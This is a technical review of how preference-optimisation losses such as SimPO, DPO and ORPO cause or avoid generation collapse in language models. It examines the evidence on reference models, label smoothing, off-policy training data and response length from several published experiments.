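After three passes, SimPO had already ruined Llama-2's answers without forming a well, which is the diffuse degradation described earlier. Different settings from SimPO's published range ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1.6$) did no better, winning on 8% of prompts. The offset doesn't seem to cause this kind of damage. SimPO's samples had a negative log-likelihood of 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token under the base model, compared with about 0.6 for samples from the base model with only SimPO's offset added.

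SimPO collapsed both Llama models when all parameters were trained for nine passes. Llama-2's dose exceeded one at step 3,000, after roughly six passes. DPO started from the same base model and did not collapse at any point, so the lack of SFT can't fully explain SimPO's failure.

The losses differ in several ways, including how they handle answer length, so the table alone does not show that demand causes the difference in results.

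### What happens when only $\beta$ changes

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test by training Llama-2-7B with per-token ranking at values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 10. The median gap that a well token had to close was 17.5 nats. Once the demand exceeded this gap, more than 95% of the lost probability went to a single token. This is good evidence that a high demand causes wells under this loss.

However, the model degraded into improbable text, much as it did under SimPO, even when setting $\beta$ to 1 or 10 lowered the demand to 5 or 0.5 nats per token. A demand of 0.5 is close to DPO's 0.3, so a low demand can't be the only reason DPO avoids collapse.

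DPO also remained stable when its demand was high. The test included values of $\beta$ down to 0.0003, which gives a demand of about 92 nats on 182-token answers, but no DPO run had a dose above one. Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability at its usual $\beta$ to its low demand, which does not explain why it was also stable at high demand.

One possible reason is that DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so its loss can get worse when both answers become less likely. Suppose a chosen answer has 200 tokens, a rejected one has 150, and both lose 1 nat of log-probability per token. The averages fall equally, so a loss that compares per-token averages does not change. The sums fall by 200 and 150 nats, so the chosen answer loses 50 nats of its lead and DPO's loss gets worse. If the rejected answer is longer, the same per-token drop improves DPO's loss. Nobody appears to have tested whether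 summing protects DPO from collapse.

The unusual SimPO settings in Li's OXRL experiments ($\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$) give a demand of 55 nats per token, about 23 times that of SimPO at $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. It is reasonable to infer that this contributed to SimPO's poor scores on the small Qwen models. However, Li did not test this, and SimPO did well at 7B with the same settings.

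### Does a reference model prevent drift?

The argument for a reference model is that DPO is derived from an objective that penalises drift from that model. SimPO's derivation has no such penalty, so a model trained with it might seem able to drift until its text breaks down.

Models drift further from their starting point under SimPO than under DPO. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) tracked this drift while training models on 500 mathematics problems. Their measure of divergence grew 214-fold under SimPO and 2.6-fold under DPO.

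But the reference model has a smaller role in DPO's loss than in the derivation. For each pair, it contributes one constant, the difference between the reference log-probabilities of the two answers. This constant changes how much weight the pair gets and how far the preferred answer must lead before the loss becomes small. It doesn't change the direction of the pair's update, and it doesn't directly penalise the model for moving probability to some third answer.

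A reference model is not enough to prevent collapse under the per-token loss. Adding one left the demand at 42 nats and only shortened the offset from 84 to 79. Llama-2 still collapsed after three passes and after nine. It also collapsed on the driving lists, onto "textt" after three passes and onto a rare Cyrillic token after nine.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, go further and argue that reference models are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent offline overoptimisation, in which a model's training score keeps improving while its answers get worse. They start by deriving SimPO from a different objective, which rewards the model for high entropy (spreading its probability over many answers) instead of closeness to a reference. The best model for that objective makes an answer's probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$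 sets the strength of the entropy reward. Solving for the reward and subtracting one answer's from the other's gives

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

This is SimPO's comparison before length averaging and the target margin, which Çağatan and Akgün treat as practical additions that the derivation doesn't supply.

In Çağatan and Akgün's own experiments, which used online reinforcement learning, the reference model did help. They trained three Pythia models, which are open research models, to summarise text. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three overoptimised with the entropy reward, while training with a reference penalty stayed stable. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models were stable with the entropy reward, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at half that rate. Çağatan and Akgün explain that the reference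 penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference model and pulls it back, whereas the entropy reward increases as an answer becomes less probable. Each result comes from a single seed, so it may be chance that only the middle-sized model failed at the lower rates.

The paper's evidence on offline training is mainly SimPO's published successes and one DPO run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. In that run, the reference model's constant stayed within a narrow range, which suggests that it works much like SimPO's fixed $\gamma$. However, the plotted values are batch averages, which can hide large differences between pairs. The claim that a reference model is not necessary still holds, because SimPO has improved many models without one. Per-token ranking collapsed even with a reference model, which is better evidence that one is not sufficient than any of the paper's own experiments.

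Two further comparisons suggest that a reference model can hinder training. Xu and colleagues raised the share of correctly ranked mathematics pairs from 50% to 73% by replacing DPO's frozen reference with a fresh copy of the model every 200 steps. SimPO reached 75%. However, these figures measure ranking, not the quality of the models' writing.

In the other comparison, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025, *SimPER*) added a reference model to a loss they had designed without one. This lowered the GSM8K score from 51.0% to 45.2% on an SFT version of Llama-3-8B and from 31.9% to 26.9% on an SFT version of Mistral-7B. Scores on a few other benchmarks rose slightly, but most fell.

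Methods without a reference model also differ greatly from one another. Xu and colleagues trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. SimPO scored 0.3 to 2 points above DPO. ORPO scored 9 to 21 points below SFT on all three models, which is worse than any ORPO result discussed so far. Xu and colleagues conclude that methods without a reference model did best, but that is not true of ORPO, which also has no reference model and came last.

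### Why the margin never comes to rest

If a missing reference model isn't the cause, the shape of the loss might be. Xu and colleagues study this with a simplified model in which a prompt has only two possible answers. They write $\Delta$ for the gap between the two log-probabilities and treat training as continuous. For DPO, with the gap measured from its starting value, this gives

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

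The right-hand side is always positive, so the gap grows without bound. SimPO has the same form, with a per-token gap and a shift for $\gamma$. The growth slows sharply, however. For large $t$, the gap is roughly $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t)$, so moving $\beta\Delta$ from 0 to 10 takes about 145 times as long as moving it from 0 to 5. Demand marks the point where growth becomes slow, so the gap can keep growing even when a loss has low demand.

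Label smoothing adds a resting point. It treats every label as if it had a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, so the loss also pushes a little in the opposite direction:

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

The two pushes balance when $e^{\beta\Delta}=(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

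With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, training widens the gap until $\beta\Delta = 2.94$ and narrows it if it exceeds that point. For SimPO with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the gap would settle at about 1.6 nats per token, below the 2.4 that the loss requires.

A missing resting point can't by itself explain why SimPO collapses and DPO doesn't, because DPO has no resting point either. Xu and colleagues confirm that DPO's gap becomes very large, reaching between 204 and 1,540 nats across seven models. IPO's loss penalises the gap for going past a fixed target, and its gap stayed between 0.5 and 7.2 nats, near the predicted value of 5.

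### What the smoothing experiments show

The theory's predictions were close to the results of a test with deliberately wrong labels, which should affect DPO in the same way as smoothing. When Xu and colleagues reversed 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels, DPO's final gap fell from 1,041 nats to 114, 97 and 64 respectively. The formula predicts about 130, 97 and 61, after they fitted one adjustment to its scale on the clean data.

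The test on SimPO is less convincing. The final gap fell steadily from 1,605 to 341 as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.2, but these values are 21 to 36 times the predicted ones. Different units may explain part of the discrepancy. The prediction is per token, while the reported gaps are probably sums over whole answers, since a gap of hundreds of nats per token is hardly plausible.

It is also unclear whether the gaps had settled. Xu and colleagues report only the values after 5,000 steps, from one seed. They say the gap for SimPO without smoothing passed 500 and was still growing, but three of the smoothed runs ended well above 500. Accuracy was between 49% and 52% at every level of smoothing, so changing where the gap settles made little practical difference.

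TPO-S, a smoothed version of SimPO, had the best average IFEval score on all three models. It beat ordinary SimPO by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points, but with five seeds per method, the 0.3-point lead could easily be due to chance. The listed settings also give the two methods different target margins, so smoothing may not explain the whole difference. Adding smoothing to DPO lowered its score by about 1 point on average.

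TPO-S uses $\beta = 0.1$, which puts its resting point at about 30 nats per token. The gap that well tokens had to close in Llama-2 was only 17.5 nats, so a finite resting point could still be far too high. But TPO-S did well on IFEval, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 in a length-averaged loss evidently doesn't ruin every model, which weakens the inference about OXRL.

None of these experiments measures how often samples turn into repetition or nonsense. Xu and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the gap for a training pair rises above 100 and then falls back below it. This happened most often when they gave the rejected answer 70–80% of its normal weight, with a similar peak at 25%. At 50% weight, the model ranked 97% of 50 tracked pairs correctly, compared with 89% at full weight, where the result ranged from 82% to 98% across seeds.

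The two-answer model also leaves out likelihood displacement, because any probability the rejected answer loses must go to the chosen one. In a real language model, both answers can become less probable while the gap stays at its resting point. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their theory cannot predict the quality of a model's answers from the gap alone.

### Tuning $\gamma$ for each model

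Xiao and colleagues varied SimPO's $\gamma$ on different models and scored the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. They report that the scores are highly sensitive to $\gamma$ and that its effect differs between models, so the best value for one model may be a poor choice for another. They also say that MT-Bench separates methods poorly, and their best SimPO runs are within 0.2 points of SimPER on four of the models. These results support tuning $\gamma$ for each model, but they don't link a badly chosen $\gamma$ to broken text.

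Their own loss, SimPER, removes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}=-P_\theta(y_w\mid x)+P_\theta(y_l\mid x),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the typical token probability that ORPO also uses. The push against a rejected answer is proportional to this probability. If it falls from 0.37 to 0.01, the push becomes 37 times weaker, regardless of how the chosen answer is doing. The push in favour of the chosen answer weakens in the same way, so SimPER has little power to rescue an answer that has already become very improbable.

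Xiao and colleagues found that SimPER lowered the chosen answers' probabilities less than SimPO did. On the two Mistral and two Llama models that Meng and colleagues had used, SimPER scored between 5 and 20 points higher than SimPO on GSM8K, and never more than half a point below the starting scores that Meng and colleagues published. Neither loss has a reference model, so this suggests that SimPO's lower GSM8K scores come from how it changes the answers' probabilities rather than from the lack of one. SimPER still requires choosing a learning rate and a training length, which can matter as much as the loss.

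### Learning rate and training length

A lower learning rate can delay collapse without preventing it. Li and colleagues used two Llama-2 runs, with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, to predict the timing of a third collapse. In both runs, the well appeared when the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reached about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. That would take 170 steps at a constant rate of 10⁻⁶ and 340 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The total is specific to this model and loss, so it isn't a safe limit for other runs.

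A low learning rate can't fully explain why SimPO often works, either. Çağatan and Akgün point out that one of the published SimPO runs on Llama 3 used a higher rate than DPO.

Even with SimPO's standard settings, training for longer can turn a successful run into a harmful one. Li and colleagues trained the public SFT version of Llama-3-8B with the settings that Meng and colleagues published for it ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, a demand of 3 nats). Between three and nine passes over the data, its win rate against the SFT model fell from 63% to 34%, although its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose from 67% to 75%. No well appeared, and none of the samples counted as repetitive or nearly empty. After nine passes, the samples were far less probable under the SFT model, at 3.86 nats per token compared with 1.35 after three.

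## Does a mismatch between the training pairs and the model cause collapse?

Training on pairs unlike a model's own writing can make DPO less effective, and sometimes harmful, but such pairs don't appear to have caused generation collapse by themselves in any controlled experiment. Mismatch also can't fully explain SimPO's failures, because training Llama-2-7B on the same pairs improved its answers with DPO but ruined them with SimPO.

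A mismatch could plausibly cause collapse because each token's probability depends on the text before it. Suppose a model usually begins a solution with "Step 1:", while both answers in a pair begin with "Let x be". The loss adjusts the probabilities of what follows "Let x be", which this model almost never writes. This also changes the probabilities after "Step 1:", because they depend on the same parameters. No term in the loss measures whether that change is an improvement, even when the loss includes a reference model. If the model had written both answers itself, training would at least compare texts that it is likely to write again.

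### Coverage and mismatch

Coverage is the extent to which the training answers include the kinds of answers the model itself would write. *3D-PROPERTIES* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers. Four of the answers appear in the data as chosen, four appear as rejected and two never appear. If each of the eight training answers starts with a probability of 12%, together they cover 96% of the model's output. If each starts with 2%, they cover 16%, and the two unseen answers share the other 84%.

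With the high-coverage start, DPO raised the best answer's probability to about 60%, but it fell again later in the 500 epochs of training. Little probability moved to the unseen answers. Yan and colleagues found that these effects were worse when the chosen answers, the rejected ones or both started at 2%.

Their explanation is less convincing than the simulation. They show that as a rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to that probability grows without limit. On-policy rejected answers start with higher probabilities, so this gradient takes longer to become large. But when a probability is tiny, a change in the model's parameters moves it by only a tiny amount, which cancels the growth. With respect to log-probabilities, the gradient is the same size for the chosen and rejected answers. The paper's appendix contains a similar result for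 individual tokens.

Nobody can list every answer that a real language model might write, so researchers usually measure mismatch by the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the training answers. Yan and colleagues report these figures for Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese–English model. Its own answers to mathematics problems average -0.36 nats per token, while the dataset's solutions average -1.43. A typical token therefore has a probability of 70% in the model's answers and 24% in the dataset's. At these averages, a 200-token solution from the dataset is about 10⁹³ times less probable than a model answer of the same length.

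Such a figure means little unless it is compared with the same figure for the model's own answers, because some models assign lower probabilities to all text. It also doesn't measure coverage. A hundred near-copies of one typical answer would all have high log-probabilities but would leave out most of what the model writes.

### The model's answers against other people's

Yan and colleagues then used DPO to train Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B on pairs for 5,826 problems from MATH. For the on-policy answers, the 33B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy answers, the chosen ones were the dataset's solutions, and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model.

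GPT-4 also graded the trained models' answers to 2,000 other MATH problems and to SuperCLUE-Math, a separate set of 1,072 problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that got full marks. The log-probabilities are for the chosen and rejected answers under the 33B model before training.

| Author of chosen / rejected | Log-probability per token | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
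|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no DPO | – | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| 33B / 33B | -0.36 / -0.36 | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset / 33B | -1.43 / -0.35 | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| 33B / Qwen | -0.35 / -1.12 | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset / Qwen | -1.28 / -1.15 | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

(The paper also averages the two tests, but its averages for the 13B model seem to give each test the other's weight, so the separate scores are safer.)

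Pairs written entirely by the 33B model did best in every column, tying for first in the last. Fully off-policy pairs lowered both of the 13B model's scores, which fits the mismatch hypothesis well. The 33B results fit it poorly, because fully off-policy pairs raised both scores and only the two mixed sets lowered the SuperCLUE score. If unfamiliar answers were the main problem, the set in which both answers are unfamiliar should have done worst.

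The 13B model gained most clearly from "on-policy" pairs, but its result is also weaker evidence for on-policy training than it looks, because the 33B model wrote the answers. Yan and colleagues reused them because the 13B model couldn't write enough good solutions. They argue that the two models write in nearly the same way and cite the log-probabilities as confirmation, but the 13B model gives these answers a log-probability of about -0.92 nats per token, compared with the 33B model's -0.36. This gap doesn't prove that the answers were unfamiliar to the 13B model, because a smaller model may be just as uncertain about its own text.

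Surprisingly, training lowered the log-probabilities of the chosen answers only in the on-policy runs, by 0.003 nats per token in the 33B model and 0.05 in the 13B model. It raised them in all the off-policy runs, including those that lowered the test scores. Likelihood displacement on the training pairs therefore can't have caused the drop in scores. Changes in the probability of text outside the pairs could have caused it, as the mismatch hypothesis predicts, but Yan and colleagues did not measure those changes.

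Yan and colleagues report no generation collapse in these runs. Each result seems to come from a single training run, and the 33B model's MATH scores after training on the four sets of pairs differed by at most 1.7 points, or 34 problems out of 2,000, so their order could be due to chance.

### When the author gives away the label

The four sets of pairs differ in who wrote the answers, as well as in how familiar the answers are. One model wrote both answers in the on-policy set, but in each of the other three sets, one author wrote every chosen answer and a different author wrote every rejected one. A model can lower DPO's loss on those three sets by learning to tell the authors apart, without learning anything about mathematics.

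Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a fixed pair of authors gives away. Take a feature that has no bearing on quality, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen author's answers that contain it and $p_r$ the share of the rejected author's. A guesser who looks only at this feature will pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

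$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one author uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the other in 30%, the guesser is right 75% of the time. More data doesn't remove this clue, because the same two authors write every pair. A feature can also seem uninformative on average but still predict the label within each subject. For example, the author who writes the chosen answers might use bullet points more often in mathematics but less often in coding. When many authors contribute and each writes both chosen and rejected answers, the clue mostly averages out, unless better answers tend to have the feature.

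To test this, Curci and colleagues started with the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which contains answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge. They made a second version with the same prompts, but with chosen answers written by Qwen3-4B and rejected answers by Qwen3-0.6B. They then trained six instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version, using a form of DPO that averages over tokens. The original data improved each of the six models on average. The Qwen3 data made three of them worse, and the other three either did not change or scored far below what they reached with the original data. Data from other pairs of models, including larger ones, gave only slightly better results.

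Other models wrote the answers in both versions, so being off-policy was not enough to make the data harmful. But the prompts had been chosen for OLMo2-1B-SFT, so they may have suited the six other models poorly. Curci and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on OLMo2-1B-SFT. The second row of changes is an average over several pairs of answer-writing models.

| OLMo2-1B-SFT | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
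|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO (%) | 61.6 | 26.9 | 14.6 | 51.9 | 38.8 |
| Change with original data (points) | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| Change with two-author data (points) | -0.3 | +0.3 | -1.1 | +0.5 | -0.1 |

They conclude that the match between data and model doesn't appear to be important. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that unsuitable prompts don't explain the poor results. It doesn't show how probable either set of answers was under OLMo2-1B-SFT, so the original answers could still have been closer to what the model would write. Some of the replacement answers came from larger OLMo 2 models, which makes a large mismatch less likely for those pairs, but the average doesn't show their individual results.

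The effect of using answers from only two models has better support. When Curci and colleagues added answers from more models, still labelling the larger model's answer in each pair as chosen instead of using a judge, most of the models they tested recovered part of the lost improvement. However, data from two models improved the Tülu 3 8B SFT model in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which introduced the method. The two studies used different starting models and prompts, and it's unclear which difference matters.

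### Answers that are better than the model's own

The quality of the answers can matter more than who wrote them. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared DPO and SimPO with two other methods under six arrangements of the data. They either used the starting model as it was or first gave it extra SFT on the dataset's chosen answers. In both cases they took the pairs from one of three sources:

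- the answers already in the dataset
- the best and worst of six answers written by the model about to be trained
- two of those six answers picked at random, then ranked

Matrenok and colleagues call the last two sources "off-policy" because the model changes after writing the answers. Most papers would call them on-policy, since the starting model wrote them. The reward model ArmoRM ranked the answers throughout, so the source of the labels did not vary.

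Each method was run with nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ under each arrangement, for a total of 54 runs for every starting model and dataset. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the run that did best on separate validation prompts.

| Starting model | Dataset | Start | SFT only | Best DPO | Best SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 23.0 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
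| | UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 9.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 25.3 | 42.1 | 44.0 |
| | UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 13.4 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

In its best runs, SimPO greatly improved both models on both datasets, so neither model is inherently unsuited to it. But those runs show little about how often the other 53 failed, or whether the failures were concentrated in one arrangement.

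The best source of pairs depended on the dataset. Magpie-Air contains answers from Llama-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model, and most methods did best with those answers. UltraFeedback's answers are worse than the starting models' own, and most methods did best there with answers the model wrote itself. If mismatch were the main concern, the model's own answers should have worked best on both datasets.

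The value of $\beta$ matters too. Matrenok and colleagues tested this with their method, QRPO, on the Tülu model and Magpie-Air. With $\beta = 0.1$, which keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, the model's own answers worked better once there were enough samples to estimate their quality. With $\beta = 0.003$, the stronger model's answers gave the best result of all. Matrenok and colleagues warn that such a low $\beta$ suits narrow benchmarks but would probably make training on many tasks unstable.

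A wider quality gap within a pair didn't always help either. In several cases DPO did better with two random answers than with the best and worst of six.

They also point out a weakness of all pairwise losses. If both answers in a pair are better than anything the model would write, the loss still pushes down the probability of the rejected one. QRPO avoids this by comparing each answer with the starting model's own answers instead of with its partner. With $\beta = 0.1$, at the start of training it raises an answer's probability only if the answer scores higher than about 77% of the starting model's answers. In one run with this setting, the chosen answers scored higher than 91% of the starting model's answers on average, and the rejected answers higher than 45%. After a brief initial fall, the chosen answers became more probable than at the start, while the rejected ones became less probable.

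SimPO can also do poorly when there is little mismatch. Matrenok and colleagues trained on LeetCode programming problems using only pairs that the Tülu model had written. The starting model passed 20.9% of the tests on average. DPO raised this to 30.2%, but SimPO reached only 22.3%, a gain within the measured noise. SimPO failed to learn here rather than collapsing, and its settings, which came from chat training, may be part of the reason.

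### Does SFT close the gap?

SFT on the chosen answers is the standard remedy for mismatch. It makes the pairs more probable under the model, but it also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, including their faults. In the table above, SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers cut both models' AlpacaEval 2 scores roughly in half. These models were already instruction-tuned, so they had little to gain from imitating answers worse than their own. A base model has more to gain, which may be why ORPO also did better when it started from SFT checkpoints than from base models.

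The closest test for SimPO is the pair of runs that Li and colleagues started from the public SFT version of Llama-3-8B. Three passes through the data improved the model, but nine made it worse. The first judge gave win rates of 63% after three passes and 34% after nine, and the second judge, ArmoRM, gave 65% and 33%, so the decline doesn't depend on the choice between these two judges. Poor training answers are an unlikely explanation, because both judges rated the dataset's chosen answers above the SFT model's on more than 70% of held-out prompts.

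The common-mode offset more than doubled in length between the two runs but did not form a well. It raised no token's score by more than 4.3 nats, compared with about 18 nats in the equivalent SimPO runs from base models. Every token's median dose was below 0.4, and the threshold is one.

SFT may have delayed a well without preventing it. Li and colleagues measured how far three candidate tokens trailed the model's top-ranked tokens before preference training. The gap was 22% wider in the SFT model than in the base model for one token, 10% wider for another and 2% narrower for the third. They also took the offset from a Llama-3.1 model that had collapsed under SimPO and added it to other models. The well token's dose was 1.27 in the Llama-3-8B base model and 1.12 in the SFT version. Both doses are above one, so such an offset would make the well token the top choice in either model.

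A lower learning rate and fewer steps could also explain why the SFT runs did better. They used a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1,107 steps for nine passes. The comparable runs from base models used 10⁻⁶ and, judging by their batch size, about 4,400 steps. Ignoring warm-up and decay, the learning rate summed over every step of the long SFT run is about 0.0007, less than half the total for even the short base-model runs. The base models were also different ones, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A fair test of SFT would hold the learning rate, number of steps and base model fixed.

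The SFT checkpoint wasn't a close match for the pairs. Meng and colleagues had trained it on UltraChat dialogues, whereas the pairs came from UltraFeedback, so it hadn't specifically learned to write like the chosen answers.

Li and colleagues' comparison of losses on Llama-2-7B is a cleaner test of mismatch because they used the same base model and pairs for each loss, so the answers were equally unfamiliar at the start. Even so, DPO improved the model's answers while SimPO ruined them.

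The two losses also moved probability to different tokens. Li and colleagues measured how much of the probability lost along the rejected answers went to the ten tokens the original model had ranked most likely at each position. This share was 77% under DPO and 4% under SimPO. In the SimPO runs from the SFT checkpoint, it was 67% after three passes and 46% after nine. Across 17 Llama-2 runs with various losses, the share correlated with win rate at 0.74 for one judge and 0.87 for the other.

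Under DPO, most of the lost probability stayed on tokens that the model already favoured, so unfamiliar pairs don't necessarily push a model away from its usual writing. A mismatch could still make SimPO's damage worse. Researchers could check by having the base model write its own pairs and repeating the SimPO run with the same number of steps and learning rate.

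## Do models collapse by exploiting response length?

Length exploitation probably doesn't cause generation collapse. In the *ECHO* experiments, Llama-2-7B collapsed under losses that ignore length by averaging over tokens, but stayed stable on the same pairs under DPO, which sums over tokens. A loss that depends on length can still do milder harm by making answers worse, and a judge that favours long answers can hide the decline.

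Response length can affect results at three points. In the data, chosen answers may tend to be longer than rejected ones, which teaches the model that longer is better. In the loss, an answer's score may depend on how many tokens it has, even when its tokens are equally predictable on average. In the evaluation, the judge may prefer the longer of two equally good answers. A model can write longer answers for any of these reasons, or because longer answers are more useful.

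### Sums, averages and padding

Suppose a 200-token answer and a 50-token answer both have an average log-probability of -1 nat per token. The sums are -200 and -50 nats, so the short answer scores 150 nats higher even though both are equally predictable per token. Dividing by length gives both answers a score of -1.

Without this division, SimPO would treat a pair very differently depending on which answer was chosen. If the long answer is chosen, the model has to raise that answer's average log-probability per token above -0.25 for it to overtake the short one, which means raising a typical token's probability from 37% to 78%. Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probability of long sequences and makes degenerate text more likely. If the short answer is chosen, its score is already much higher than the long one's, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and no target margin, the pair's weight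 in the update is about 3 in 10 million, compared with almost 1 when the long answer is chosen. The model would therefore learn almost entirely from pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, even if the data contained equal numbers of both kinds.

DPO starts without this imbalance because the model being trained still gives each answer the same probability as the reference model does. Length matters once training begins, because the same change in log-probability per token adds up to a larger total change for a longer answer.

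Averaging can instead reward predictable padding. If a stock introduction adds 50 tokens at -0.1 each to the 50-token answer, the total log-probability falls from -50 to -55, but the average rises from -1 to -0.55. With $\beta = 2.5$, SimPO's score for the answer rises by 1.1, more than a typical target margin, even though the introduction adds no new content.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, describe the same weakness with Bayes' rule:

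$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(x \mid y) + \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_\theta(x).$$

The term $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ measures how common an answer is regardless of the prompt. It is high for phrases like "That's a great question", and dividing by length doesn't remove it. A reference model roughly cancels it, but only while the trained model stays close to the reference.

However, offline training never scores the padded answer. In online reinforcement learning, a model could write the stock introduction, receive a higher score and learn to repeat it. A model trained on fixed pairs can only generalise from the answers in the data. If chosen answers open with a stock phrase more often than rejected ones, the model may start using such phrases on new prompts. The arithmetic shows a flaw in the score, but it doesn't show that SimPO makes models pad their answers.

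### SimPO without length normalisation

Meng and colleagues tested the value of averaging by removing it from SimPO. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 500 technical questions with those of an older GPT-4.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Score with averaging (%) | Score without (%) | Change in answer length without averaging |
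|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.5 | 11.9 | +26% |
| | Arena-Hard | 16.6 | 9.4 | +22% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 32.1 | 19.1 | -6% |
| | Arena-Hard | 21.0 | 16.3 | +26% |

They found that the models without averaging wrote "long and repetitive patterns". This is the most direct evidence linking a length-dependent loss to broken text, but it is far from showing general collapse. Both models still scored higher than their starting models on both benchmarks, so many of their answers must have been usable, and the paper doesn't report how many were repetitive. The Instruct model also lost 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 while writing slightly shorter answers, so extra length can't explain the whole decline.

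The researchers also checked whether longer held-out answers had higher average log-probabilities under each trained model. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. The SFT model, before preference training, had a correlation close to ordinary SimPO's. The correlation does not predict how much a model writes, since DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO but usually gave shorter answers.

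Adding averaging to DPO raised the Mistral SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1% to 21.0% but lowered the Instruct model's from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The SFT model trained on pairs with a strong length bias, whereas the Instruct model's chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths, so averaging had little bias to correct.

Liao and colleagues report that RMiPO, their SimPO-like loss, still improves performance without length normalisation. RMiPO replaces SimPO's fixed target margin with one that depends on pointwise mutual information, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y)$. A stock phrase that is equally probable with and without the prompt adds nothing to this quantity. Pairs whose chosen answer is clearly more specific to the prompt get a smaller margin, and the others get a larger one. The damage in the SimPO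 ablation may therefore depend on the rest of the loss as well as on the lack of length normalisation. However, better performance doesn't rule out longer or more repetitive answers.

### Answers can get longer or shorter

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, found that the same method can lengthen answers in one setting and shorten them in another. The loss alone therefore does not determine length. They had two Llama instruction-tuned models answer prompts from UltraFeedback and from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, and used a reward model to label the best and worst answers. The table combines their results with those of Meng and colleagues and shows how much the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 changed from the starting model.

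| Source | Starting model | Prompts and answers | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B, SFT | UltraFeedback | +62% | +104% |
| | Llama-3-8B, SFT | UltraFeedback | +46% | +66% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback prompts, own answers | +8% | +31% |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback prompts, own answers | -2% | -5% |
| Li, Huzhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback prompts, own answers | +14% | -8% |
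| | | HelpSteer2 prompts, own answers | +2% | +4% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | UltraFeedback prompts, own answers | +3% | -5% |
| | | HelpSteer2 prompts, own answers | -3% | -2% |

Answers still grew longer despite SimPO's averaging. SimPO doubled the length of the Mistral SFT model's answers, and it lengthened answers more than DPO did in three of the four experiments by Meng and colleagues. The SFT models initially wrote short answers, so some of the growth was probably useful, and their scores rose even after AlpacaEval 2's correction for length.

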